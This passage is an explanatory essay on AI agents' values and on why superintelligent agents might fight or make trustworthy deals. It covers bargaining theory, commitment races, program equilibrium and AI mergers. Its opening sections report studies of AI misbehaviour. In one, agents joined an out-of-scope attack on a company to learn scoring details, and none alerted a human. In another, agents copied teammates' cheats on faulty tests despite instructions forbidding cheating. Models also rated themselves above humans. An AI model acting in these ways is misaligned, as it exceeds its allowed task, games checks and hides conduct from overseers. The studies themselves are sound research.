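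Much of this apparent benevolence may have required little sacrifice. Many of the volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their own chances, and one reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". About 95 percent of the agents were instances of a single unreleased model, and the agents had nearly the same aim, so helping the group often served that aim. An OpenAI researcher also said that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. When Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scoring and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group, including some that wanted both. Perrault and Wilder cite the incident as a case where public evidence can't settle whether agents valued the group for its own sake.

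The agents showed much less concern for the company they were attacking. As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90 percent of them joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would have meant manipulating a real person. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent tried to alert a human. One admitted that the attack was out of scope but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

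The investigators could not read most of the material themselves, so they relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. They caught these instances making errors. The main numbers are probably sound, but the accounts of individual agents' motives are less certain.

### How cheating spreads

The agent that continued because its peers were doing it may have been typical. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating, but they could report the fault or submit honest work that failed the test.

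When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of agents who saw these cheats still cheated. On a new problem, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32 percent of those who had not.

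Vaid then built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one agent always cheated. On the first problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When some honest agents warned the rest about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 percent.

The agents did not need to care about one another for this to happen, because an agent that learns what is normal from its peers can pick up bad behaviour as easily as good. An agent that sees a cheat accepted can infer that cheating is allowed and also learn how to do it. Both effects seem to matter, since acceptance made copying much more common, but many agents copied rejected cheats too.

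Not all models copied their teammates' cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this. But Opus 5.5 was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and he cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### More definite values

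Capability seems to have a clearer effect on how consistent a model's values are than on how kind they are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then estimated an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome, so that the chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

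P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))).

Φ turns the difference between the average utilities into a probability, which is one half if they are equal and gets closer to 1 the more *x*'s average exceeds the other. The better this formula predicts a model's answers, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

Larger models fitted the formula better. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1 percent.

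An agent can be coherent without being kind, since even a perfect paperclip maximiser would have no cycles in its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also found cases in which models valued themselves above humans, though these were answers to questions, not actions. They changed a model's values by training it to match the preferences of a citizen assembly, which made it less politically biased, even in new scenarios.

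This fits the differences between developers in Affonso's games and the effect of a little extra training on Mistral. Greater capability may give a model more definite values and help it act on them, while training has more influence than capability does over what those values are. That is roughly what we would expect from the orthogonality thesis, although a few dozen models built by similar methods are weak evidence about all possible minds.

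None of these experiments gave a model anything like a superintelligence's power over humans. Perrault and Wilder came closest by offering a model 100 credits to let another instance shut down. The other instance could not resist and would not be told of the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol took the credits less than half the time with most partners, but often did when the other was its own continuation or a different model with similar capabilities. Claude Fable 5.1 almost always refused, though it was more willing to accept if the other instance spent its spare credits on video games.

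## Why would superintelligent agents fight when they could bargain?

Two superintelligences of similar strength would each have a selfish reason to make a deal, since a war could badly damage both. Rival states have the same reason, yet they still go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why, and later work on conflict between AI systems builds on his answer.

Both sides in a war suffer losses they could have avoided by agreeing beforehand to the settlement it produced. Fearon therefore considered several familiar explanations of war incomplete. Each side may have expected to gain more than it lost, or there may have been no world government to stop them, but neither fact explains why they failed to find a deal that both preferred.

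Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100 points. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and each side suffers 10 points of damage whoever wins. A can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 points from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 points is better for both. More generally, if *p* is A's chance of winning, and *a* and *b* are the damage to A and B as fractions of the prize, both do better than by fighting when A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range widens as war becomes more destructive.

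The argument holds even if neither side is kind. It assumes that each side has some true probability of winning, that the two sides can divide the prize however they like, and that neither prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff. Fearon found two main reasons why rational sides might still fail to reach such a deal, and neither is a failure of intelligence. One side may have information that it cannot share convincingly or safely, or the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep their word.

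### Private information

Now suppose A does not know how strong B is. With probability *q*, B is strong, and A would win a war only 30 percent of the time. Otherwise B is weak, and A would win 60 percent of the time, as before. A strong B can expect 70 − 10 = 60 points from war and will refuse anything less, while a weak B will accept 30. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

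| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | B accepts and A keeps 70 | B fights and A expects 20 |
| 60 points | B accepts and A keeps 40 | B accepts and A keeps 40 |

The low offer brings A an average of 70(1 − *q*) + 20*q* = 70 − 50*q* points, so it beats the high offer whenever *q* is below 0.6. If *q* is one half, A expects 45 points from the low offer and makes it despite an even chance of war. A has calculated correctly, and a smarter agent with the same information would make the same offer. *War Is in the Error Term* compares explaining a particular war of this kind to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads.

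B could tell A that it is strong, but a weak B would say the same thing, because it would get 60 points instead of 30 if A believed the claim. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. German leaders had expected "some blustering" from Russia, and Fearon writes that such warnings had little effect on their beliefs. A state can make its warnings more believable by doing something a bluffer would not risk, such as mobilising its army, but this can itself start the war.

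If a strong B could prove its strength instead of just claiming it, A would offer 60 points and there would be no war. Both could gain, because avoiding the war saves 20 points for them to share. A weak B could not hide its weakness for long, since A would take a lack of proof as a sign of it. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series written with Martin and DiGiovanni, Clifton notes that the mere possibility of proof is sometimes enough to make agents reveal all their private information.

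Proving its strength can also weaken a side. Suppose B is strong only because it has found a flaw in A's defences. If B reveals the flaw, A will repair it, and B's chance of winning will fall from 70 to 40 percent. A will then offer only 30 points, so B does better to keep the flaw secret and fight, which gives it an expected 60 points.

Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, as did most European observers. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Japanese had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much their own army had improved. They repeatedly offered to compromise, but Russia saw no need to make real concessions. Japan could not correct Russia's misjudgment of the odds, because Russia had no reason to believe mere claims, and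 explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

Superintelligences might be better than states at proving things to one another, but they might also have more to hide. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that disagreements about strength are especially likely between humans and AIs with roughly human abilities, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and the two sides might analyse the same information differently. The first two problems could also arise between superintelligences, especially if each kept inventing weapons the other had never seen.

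### When power shifts

A deal can fail even if neither side has secrets. Suppose A and B are equally strong now, but A is growing and will later have a 90 percent chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100 points. They can divide the prize only later, and each would lose 10 points in a war at any time. B can expect 50 − 10 = 40 points from fighting now. If B waits, A can expect 90 − 10 = 80 points from war and will refuse to take less, so B will get at most 20 points and does better to attack now.

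Both sides would prefer a deal in which A later gives B 45 points and keeps 55 to a war now, from which each expects only 40. But once A has grown, it can get at least 80 points by breaking its promise, and B knows this. The problem doesn't depend on A being especially greedy or on B misunderstanding it. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

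B may still attack even if A compensates it in advance. Suppose the prize yields 100 points every year, and both sides value a point next year at 0.9 points now. The whole stream is worth 1,000 points, so with an even chance of winning and 10 points lost to fighting, B can expect 500 − 10 = 490 from war now. If A's chance of winning rises to 90 percent within a year, B can expect only 100 − 10 = 90 from war at that point, and A will have no reason to leave B more than that. Even if A gives B all 100 points in the first year, waiting is worth only 100 + 0.9 × 90 = 181 points to B, which is less than 490, so B attacks.

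A less patient B would accept the payment. If B valued a point next year at half a point now, the stream would be worth 200 to it, fighting now would be worth 90, and waiting could be worth up to 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 105. Patience makes B more willing to fight here because B cares more about the years in which it will be weak, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma patience helps players cooperate.

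War is also easier to prevent when power shifts slowly. If A's chance of winning rose by only 1 percentage point in the first year, A could keep the patient B from attacking by giving it 58 of that year's 100 points. On these numbers, this can prevent war as long as A's chance rises by no more than about 5.7 percentage points in that year. An AI that improved itself might go from equality to dominance in weeks, and a few weeks' income would be far too little to compensate its rival. Goldstein expects sudden shifts because AI abilities can jump as developers add data and computing power, and because AIs may speed up their own improvement.

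Two superintelligences that improved at the same rate would not have this problem, since only relative strength matters. If one improved faster, it could share its improvements with its rival. Fearon points out that a rising state can have reason to give away some of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. But a superintelligence might find it hard to prove that it had shared everything.

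An agent's goals might change as it gains power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure other countries if powerful AI were about to give it a decisive advantage. It distinguishes a power shift, in which the gains from breaking a promise outgrow any penalty, from a type shift, in which overwhelming power changes what a government wants. A rival might therefore trust the government's present intentions but not its future ones. A superintelligence would raise the same doubt if its goals drifted as it learned.

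*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states are unlikely to start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless. But much of this reassurance depends on governments failing to see what is coming. A superintelligence would be more likely to notice that a rival was about to overtake it, so better foresight could increase the risk of war.

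If B does wait, the peace may be very bad for it. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) observes that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, which can be less than it had before the two met. In the first example, B might have had half of the prize before A grew, and would now have to accept between 0 and 20 points. Mohseni warns that the same could happen to humans once they have no leverage over an AI, unless it cares about them enough.

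### First strikes and prizes that nobody can split

Promises are also hard to trust when a surprise attack brings a large advantage. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated interaction does not help, because the victim will be dead and unable to retaliate.

In our example, suppose that A wins 75 percent of the time if it strikes first and 45 percent if B does. A can expect 75 − 10 = 65 points from a surprise attack, and B can expect 55 − 10 = 45 from one of its own. They would need 110 points to give each side as much as it could expect from attacking, but there are only 100. No split is safe if striking first improves A's chance of winning by more than the combined cost of war, which here is 20 percentage points. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking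 first had often been this large between states, and thought it usually made other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of possible deals. The advantage might be larger between AIs if one could disable the other before it had time to respond.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested how language models behave in a game like this. Agents could send messages, but in each period their only choices were to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. War often broke out at the beginning. Adding more players or a known final period delayed it, but games still averaged only 0.5 peaceful periods before war with more players and 1.7 with a known final period. In the basic version, some agents reasoned that they should strike first as a precaution, and others tried to keep the peace. Because the agents had only two choices, the results show more about how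 fear can lead to war than about how well models bargain.

Some prizes seem impossible to split. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and two superintelligences might disagree about who should control an irreplaceable site. Fearon thought such cases were rarer than they seem, because one side can usually compensate the other for giving up its claim.

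The sides could also draw lots. If A had a 60 percent chance of winning the draw, each side would have the same chance as in a war, without losing 10 points to the fighting. But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing, while a war would still be worth 30 points to it, so it would have a reason to fight. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible prizes are another case of the commitment problem. If both sides could bind themselves to accept the result of the draw, they would not need to fight.

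### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how agents' ability to bind themselves could cause a war, even though it may seem to solve most of these problems. He considers agents that look only at the consequences of their choices. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless doing so would invite too many more.

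In the first example, where any share for A between 50 and 70 points beats war for both sides, the two might normally settle on 60 for A and 40 for B. If A first commits to fighting unless it gets 69, B must choose between 31 points and a war worth 30, so it gives in. If B instead commits first to fighting unless it gets 49, A settles for 51. If each makes its commitment before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to 118 and they fight.

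If B has not bound itself, A gains 9 points by binding itself, getting 69 instead of 60. If B has bound itself, A loses only 1 point by doing the same, getting 50 from war instead of 51 from giving in. A should therefore bind itself unless it is at least 90 percent sure that B already has, and the same is true of B. A more destructive war would not remove the temptation to bind itself, because the agent that gave in would concede even more to avoid war.

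Kokotajlo compares this to Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. The outcome depends on what each agent knows when it decides, not on which decides first in time. If B works out that A will commit to a demand before choosing its own, B gives in. If A never considered B's response, B could not have influenced A's choice. Thinking longer about a rival can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, which gives agents a reason to commit early, when they know less and are more likely to commit to something foolish.

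Even an attempt to prevent bullying could go wrong. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. One uses John Nash's rule, which picks the split with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of matter, B has no use for more than 50, and both get nothing without a deal. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. The other rule gives A about 67 and B about 33, so that each gets two thirds of its best possible result. If A has committed itself to the second rule and B to the first, each regards the other as a bully. When they meet, perhaps years later, they could be locked into a war even though each adopted its rule to be fair.

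People rarely get into such situations, partly because they find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. An AI that can rewrite its own code might be able to make a threat like this and remove its own ability to back down. It might also be harder to punish than a person, and so have less reason to worry about its reputation.

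One reply is that a well-designed agent would not simply give in to unfair demands. Clifton points to work by Yudkowsky on bargaining between agents with different standards of fairness, in which an agent refuses unfair demands just often enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points, both get nothing if B refuses A's demand, and B considers an even split fair. If A demands 60 points, B can accept slightly less than five times in six, so that A expects slightly less than 50. If A demands 55 because it believes this is fair, B needs to refuse only slightly more than one time in 11, so a small disagreement about fairness creates only a small chance that both get nothing.

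This policy deters agents that expect it. But an agent that committed to demanding 60 because it guessed B would give in will still demand 60, and about one time in six both will lose everything. B's policy is also a commitment, and B has to choose it without knowing what other agents have already committed to.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, argues that agents do not have to rush to commit. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it does not look at its rival's commitment before making its own. The essay also proposes penalties that grow with the size of the disagreement. In its example, two agents each claim 51 percent of a pie, and each destroys a little of the other's share in response. Both end up with 47 percent, which wastes only 6 percent of the pie.

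The author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the essay's argument. An agent could do better by making an exception and giving in to rivals that had bound themselves without foreseeing it. But if agents do this, those that bind themselves without thinking win after all, and the race may start again. The author still thinks gradual penalties could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster, but only if both sides adopt them. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

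### Goals that favour conflict

So far, we have assumed that each agent wants only a large share for itself. Clifton also considers agents with conflict-prone preferences, such as spite or a wish to go on punishing anyone who refuses their terms. An agent with an extreme preference like this may lose nothing by fighting, in which case no deal would be better for it than war. Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, but milder versions would still make every other cause of war more dangerous.

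Suppose A and B each dislike the other's gains half as much as they like their own. In the first example, A prefers peace only if it gets more than about 57 points, and B only if A gets less than about 63. The range of deals that both prefer to war shrinks from 20 points to fewer than 7. If each dislikes the other's gains as much as it likes its own, the range disappears, because the harm war does to its rival fully makes up for its own losses.

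A taste for gambling has a similar effect. If A needs at least 80 points for a project and has no use for fewer, no deal that B would accept gives A enough. A then prefers war, because it has a 60 percent chance of winning the whole prize, which would leave it 90 points after losses from the war. A single-minded superintelligence could have such a goal without wishing anyone harm.

Training could produce spite by accident. If developers reward an AI for beating its opponents rather than for its absolute performance, it can improve its ranking by hurting its opponents, even when doing so leaves it worse off. Evolution may have favoured spite and hostility to outsiders among animals and people for similar reasons. An AI that learns by imitating people could also become more aggressive than those people would want on reflection. Developers could reduce the danger by finding and removing training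 tasks that reward harming others.

### Would they simply agree on who would win?

Optimists expect superintelligences to avoid most of these traps. Two such agents could compare their evidence, agree on how a war would probably end, and divide the prize accordingly. In the first example, A would take 60 points and B 40, leaving each 10 points better off than if they had fought. If they could not agree on a forecast, they could run a simulated war, or fight a real one over 1 percent of the prize and apply the result to the rest. They might also find ways to make binding promises that people cannot.

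Even then, they might spend a lot on weapons that they never use. Suppose A can raise its chance of winning from 60 to 70 percent by spending 5 points on weapons. Its share of the settlement would rise by 10 points, for a net gain of 5. If B then did the same, their shares would return to what they were before, and each would be 5 points poorer. To avoid this waste, they would have to reach an agreement before arming.

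Two agents could also agree on every fact, including the likely result of a war, and still disagree about the split, because more than one split is reasonable. Suppose A would lose 5 points by fighting and B would lose 25. A could then expect 55 points from war and B could expect 15, so any share for A between 55 and 85 would be better for both. B might propose 60 for A, to match A's chance of winning. A might insist on 70, the middle of the range, arguing that B has more to lose.

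Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that neither greater intelligence nor alignment with human values would reliably solve this problem. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, both the American and Soviet governments would have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to one. Torges does not think making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would have guaranteed a peaceful end. Many rules for dividing gains are reasonable, and two skilled bargainers may still choose different ones.

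The agents may not agree on the facts either. An agent deciding whether a threat is a bluff has to start with some estimate of how common bluffs are, and two reasonable agents can start with different estimates. In AI systems, these estimates might depend on accidents of training, such as which opponents a system faced. More evidence can bring the agents closer together, but it is hard to observe how a rival would behave in a war that has never happened.

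Torges suggests that AIs trained separately might learn different ideas of an acceptable offer, as human cultures do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Average offers from Western university students are usually between 42 and 48 percent, but the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. There is also some evidence that people cooperate less with members of other cultures, though Torges considers it weak because distrust of strangers could explain it too.

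The agents could negotiate over which rule to use, but each rule favours one side, so this would be another bargaining problem. Torges describes the result as "incompatibility problems all the way down". The agents might still reach a deal. People often agree on a split without agreeing on a theory of fairness, and two agents that both expect a terrible war have a strong reason to stop arguing. Torges accepts that many advanced AIs may be reasonable enough to work out an acceptable rule together. But he sees no guarantee that training will make them so, and an AI might have committed to a rule before the discussion began.

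The optimists' case is strongest for mature superintelligences that have time to inspect each other thoroughly. Clifton thinks the danger may be greater earlier, when AIs could start a devastating conflict but could not yet redesign themselves to be more trustworthy. An AI that paused to make itself easier to inspect might also fall behind its rivals. Partial progress could even make things worse, since an agent that becomes slightly better at making binding commitments may use them to threaten others. Some civilisations may also be so complex that nobody could verify how willing they are to fight without running enormous simulations.

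Torges thinks today's developers may be better placed than the AIs they build to prevent such conflicts. The developers don't yet know which bargaining rule would favour their own system, so they have less reason to quarrel over the choice. They may also care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about gaining a slightly larger share. They could agree to train compatible systems or to build a single system together. In a close race, however, each developer may settle on its system's approach to bargaining before seeing what its rivals have chosen.

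## How could superintelligent agents make agreements they can trust?

Two agents can both want a deal and still fight because neither trusts the other to keep it. People use courts, deposits and reputations to discourage each other from breaking promises. Superintelligent agents might have other options, because software can reveal and change how it makes decisions. They could read each other's code, give themselves a goal of keeping promises, merge into a single agent, or arrange for any conflict between them to do less damage.

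### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose two players in a single prisoner's dilemma write programs to choose their moves, and each program can first read the other's code. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), four separate works, the first from 1984, describe the same program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In one of them, published in 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

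If both players submit the simple program, each gets 3 points. If one submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the one who switched gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch. The programs can check how alike they are, so the players don't have to guess, as superrational players do.

The weakness is that the code must match exactly. An extra space makes both programs defect, and so does a different wording of the same rule, such as "defect if the programs differ, and otherwise cooperate". In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Two superintelligences from different developers would almost never have identical code.

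Barasz and colleagues studied programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, who showed that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

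If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" could be proved, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate itself. This follows from their code, so the proof system can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. This works even if they are written in different programming languages. A version of it also works when each program searches only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough.

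Whether the programs cooperate depends on what they try to prove. If each looked for a proof that the other would defect, and defected on finding one, the same reasoning would make both defect.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn FairBot 5 points. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and correct it with PrudentBot, a program that also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it exploits any program that always cooperates. Agents like this could trust one another completely and still exploit a partner that never retaliates.

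### Simulation

A program could instead run the other program and copy its move. But if both do this, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever finishes. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solves this by having the program cooperate immediately with some small probability, and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the result. If that probability is 5 percent, two such programs run a chain of 19 simulations on average before one cooperates immediately, and every program above it in the chain copies that cooperation. An opponent that always defects gets 5 points 5 percent of the time and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.2, so it would do better to cooperate and get 3.

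Larger groups are harder to handle because when each program has to simulate two others, each simulation starts two more, and the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs access to the same random numbers. Without them, two programs can simulate a third and get different results, so that one detects a defection and punishes it while the other does not. An agent that defects only occasionally can exploit this mismatch.

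Even when the method works, the agreement may be a bad one. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if all the others tried to minimize its score. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. The first gets 1.8 points on average and the second gets 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second player's program will always defect if the first submits any other program, which would leave the first with 1 point. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld says that game theorists often see this variety of outcomes as good news, but that he has very mixed feelings about it.

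### What if nobody can read the code?

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do. Simulation has an advantage over proof because an agent can run a network without understanding it.

But an agent that gives its rival a working copy of itself also reveals its secrets and lets the rival practise defeating it without limit. A computer that both sides trusted could run the simulations and report only the moves, though they would first have to agree on who should build it. Each would also have to make sure that the network it tested was the one actually controlling the other agent.

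Oesterheld expects that agents will usually see only part of each other's code. Two language models, for instance, might see each other's written instructions but not the networks that interpret them. Partial information could even help. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies agents that learn only how similar they are, and Oesterheld says that under some conditions this makes good agreements possible without adding bad ones.

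### A goal of keeping promises

An agent that can't prove how it will act in every situation might still be able to show what it wants, for example by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal that others can verify. Bostrom notes that agents that can change their goals easily and openly could use this to enforce deals among themselves.

This might stop shifts in power from causing preventive wars. In the earlier example, B attacked because A, once stronger, could get 25 points more from war than from keeping its promise. Suppose A changes itself so that keeping the promise is worth over 25 points more to it than before. It will then prefer to keep its word, and B can safely wait. A benefits too, because it gets 55 points instead of the 40 it could expect from an immediate war.

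The change should also last, since agents have reason to protect their final goals. However, the arrangement works only if B can verify the change. A could show B a changed version of itself while an unchanged copy ran elsewhere, or define "promise" so narrowly that the deal with B did not count. B would have to examine both A's goals and anything else that controlled A's weapons.

A goal of honouring commitments can also make an agent more dangerous. If threats count as commitments, the agent will carry them out even when it would rather back down, which would help it bully others in a commitment race. A rival would therefore want to know which kinds of commitment the goal covers.

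### Merging into one agent

Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, while a merger creates a large organisation whose employees may not do what the owners want. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) argued that merging would be much more attractive for AIs. They could build a new AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, give it everything they owned and shut down. The new AI would do what its makers wanted because they had designed it to.

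Dai thought verification would also be easier, because two AIs can watch every step in the construction of a new one, whereas an AI that has existed for years could be running almost any code. Tim Freeman, who discussed such mergers on the same mailing list, suggested that a single AI could prove what code it runs in a similar way, by letting others watch the construction of a replacement, then transferring its resources to the replacement and shutting down. In a merger, the two sides could transfer their resources a little at a time, so neither could gain much by stopping halfway.

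Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Minds that could not merge might instead rewrite themselves to share one goal, with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. He noted that this process could stop when only two groups were left, because nobody else could act as the third party.

The usual formula for the new AI's goal comes from the economist John Harsanyi. If *U*₁ and *U*₂ measure how well an outcome satisfies each party, the new AI tries to make

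*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

as large as possible on average, where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ say how much each party counts. If the two parties have the same beliefs, any plan that can't be improved for one without harming the other maximises such a sum for some pair of weights.

Dai soon noticed problems with this formula. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), he imagined one AI that needs 60 percent of the universe for paperclips and another that needs 60 percent for staples, with neither getting any benefit from less. With equal weights, their merged successor would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would refuse to merge. Both might agree to a successor that tossed a coin and then pursued the winner's goal, but under the formula, a coin toss is no better than choosing the likelier goal.

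His other example concerned beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units to each of them, and each attempt to open it uses up something worth 2 units. Each is 90 percent sure it knows the combination, but their combinations differ. On its own, each AI would try to open the safe, because it would expect to get 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance, expect only 1.35 units and leave the safe alone. Each AI would therefore prefer not to merge.

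### When the parties disagree about the facts

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what the merged agent should do when its makers have different beliefs. It should not average them. It should judge how well a plan serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and it should give more weight over time to the party that better predicts what it observes. In symbols, it chooses the action that maximises

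*w*₁*P*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂*E*₂.

Here *P*₁ is the probability that the first party's beliefs assigned to everything the agent has observed so far, and *E*₁ is how well the first party would now expect the action to serve its goals. *P*₂ and *E*₂ are the same for the second party.

Suppose the weights start out equal, and the parties disagree about whether a distant planet has water. The first puts the chance at 0.9, and the second puts it at 0.3. If the agent finds water, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 3 to 1. If it finds none, they become proportional to 0.05 and 0.35, or 1 to 7.

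The parties accept this for the same reason people with different opinions make bets. Each expects, by its own beliefs, to end up with about 69 percent of the weight on average, compared with 50 percent if the weights never moved. Critch gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 27, which is better than the 20 they would get from a certain half, and they couldn't get this deal from a robot with fixed weights.

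But one of them will get no cake. A party to a merger could likewise lose nearly all its influence by being wrong. If the first party proved right in five independent disagreements like the one about the planet, the weights would be 243 to 1 in its favor. The loser could not withdraw, because it would already have given up its resources and shut down. Critch's result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Superintelligences that shared their evidence might disagree about very little, in which case the weights would barely change.

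### Who sets the first weights?

Merging ensures that the parties keep an agreement, but they still have to reach one. Critch points out that the second party would never agree to a plan that serves only the first, even though no other plan is better for both. How much weight each party can demand depends on what it would get if the talks failed. He warns that this gives both a reason to exaggerate.

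It also gives them a reason to become more threatening. In the first example of bargaining before a war, A could expect 50 points from fighting over a prize worth 100, and B could expect 30. If they merge instead and equally split the 20 points this saves, A gets 60 and B gets 40. Suppose A builds a weapon that raises B's losses in a war from 10 points to 25 without improving A's chance of winning. B can then expect only 15 points from war, so merging saves 35 points, and an equal split gives A 67.5 and B 32.5. A gains 7.5 points without using the weapon.

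The successor would then permanently serve A's goals more than B's, even after it had dismantled the weapon. Agents that expected to merge might therefore spend the years beforehand building up their power to hurt one another. They could agree to ignore such weapons when setting the weights, but they would first have to agree on which weapons were only for making threats.

### Making conflict less destructive

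The fourth approach is to reduce the damage when agents fail to agree. Tobias Baumann suggested that an agent could protect what it values by adopting a surrogate goal. For example, an AI that runs hospitals might have a rival that could threaten to destroy them. The AI could change itself to care just as much about a worthless statue. If the rival can destroy the statue slightly more easily, it will threaten the statue instead. The AI is as likely to give in as before, so the rival loses nothing by the change, but if the AI refuses and the rival carries out its threat, it destroys the statue rather than the hospitals.

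The new goal must have the right strength. If the AI cares too little about the statue, the rival will keep threatening the hospitals. If it cares too much, it will give in more often than before. The rival must also believe that the AI really cares about the statue.

A surrogate goal of this kind is a safe Pareto improvement, a term Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer used in 2022. It means a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, and can leave some better off, however they would have played the original game. The players don't have to predict how the original game would have gone or agree on what is fair.

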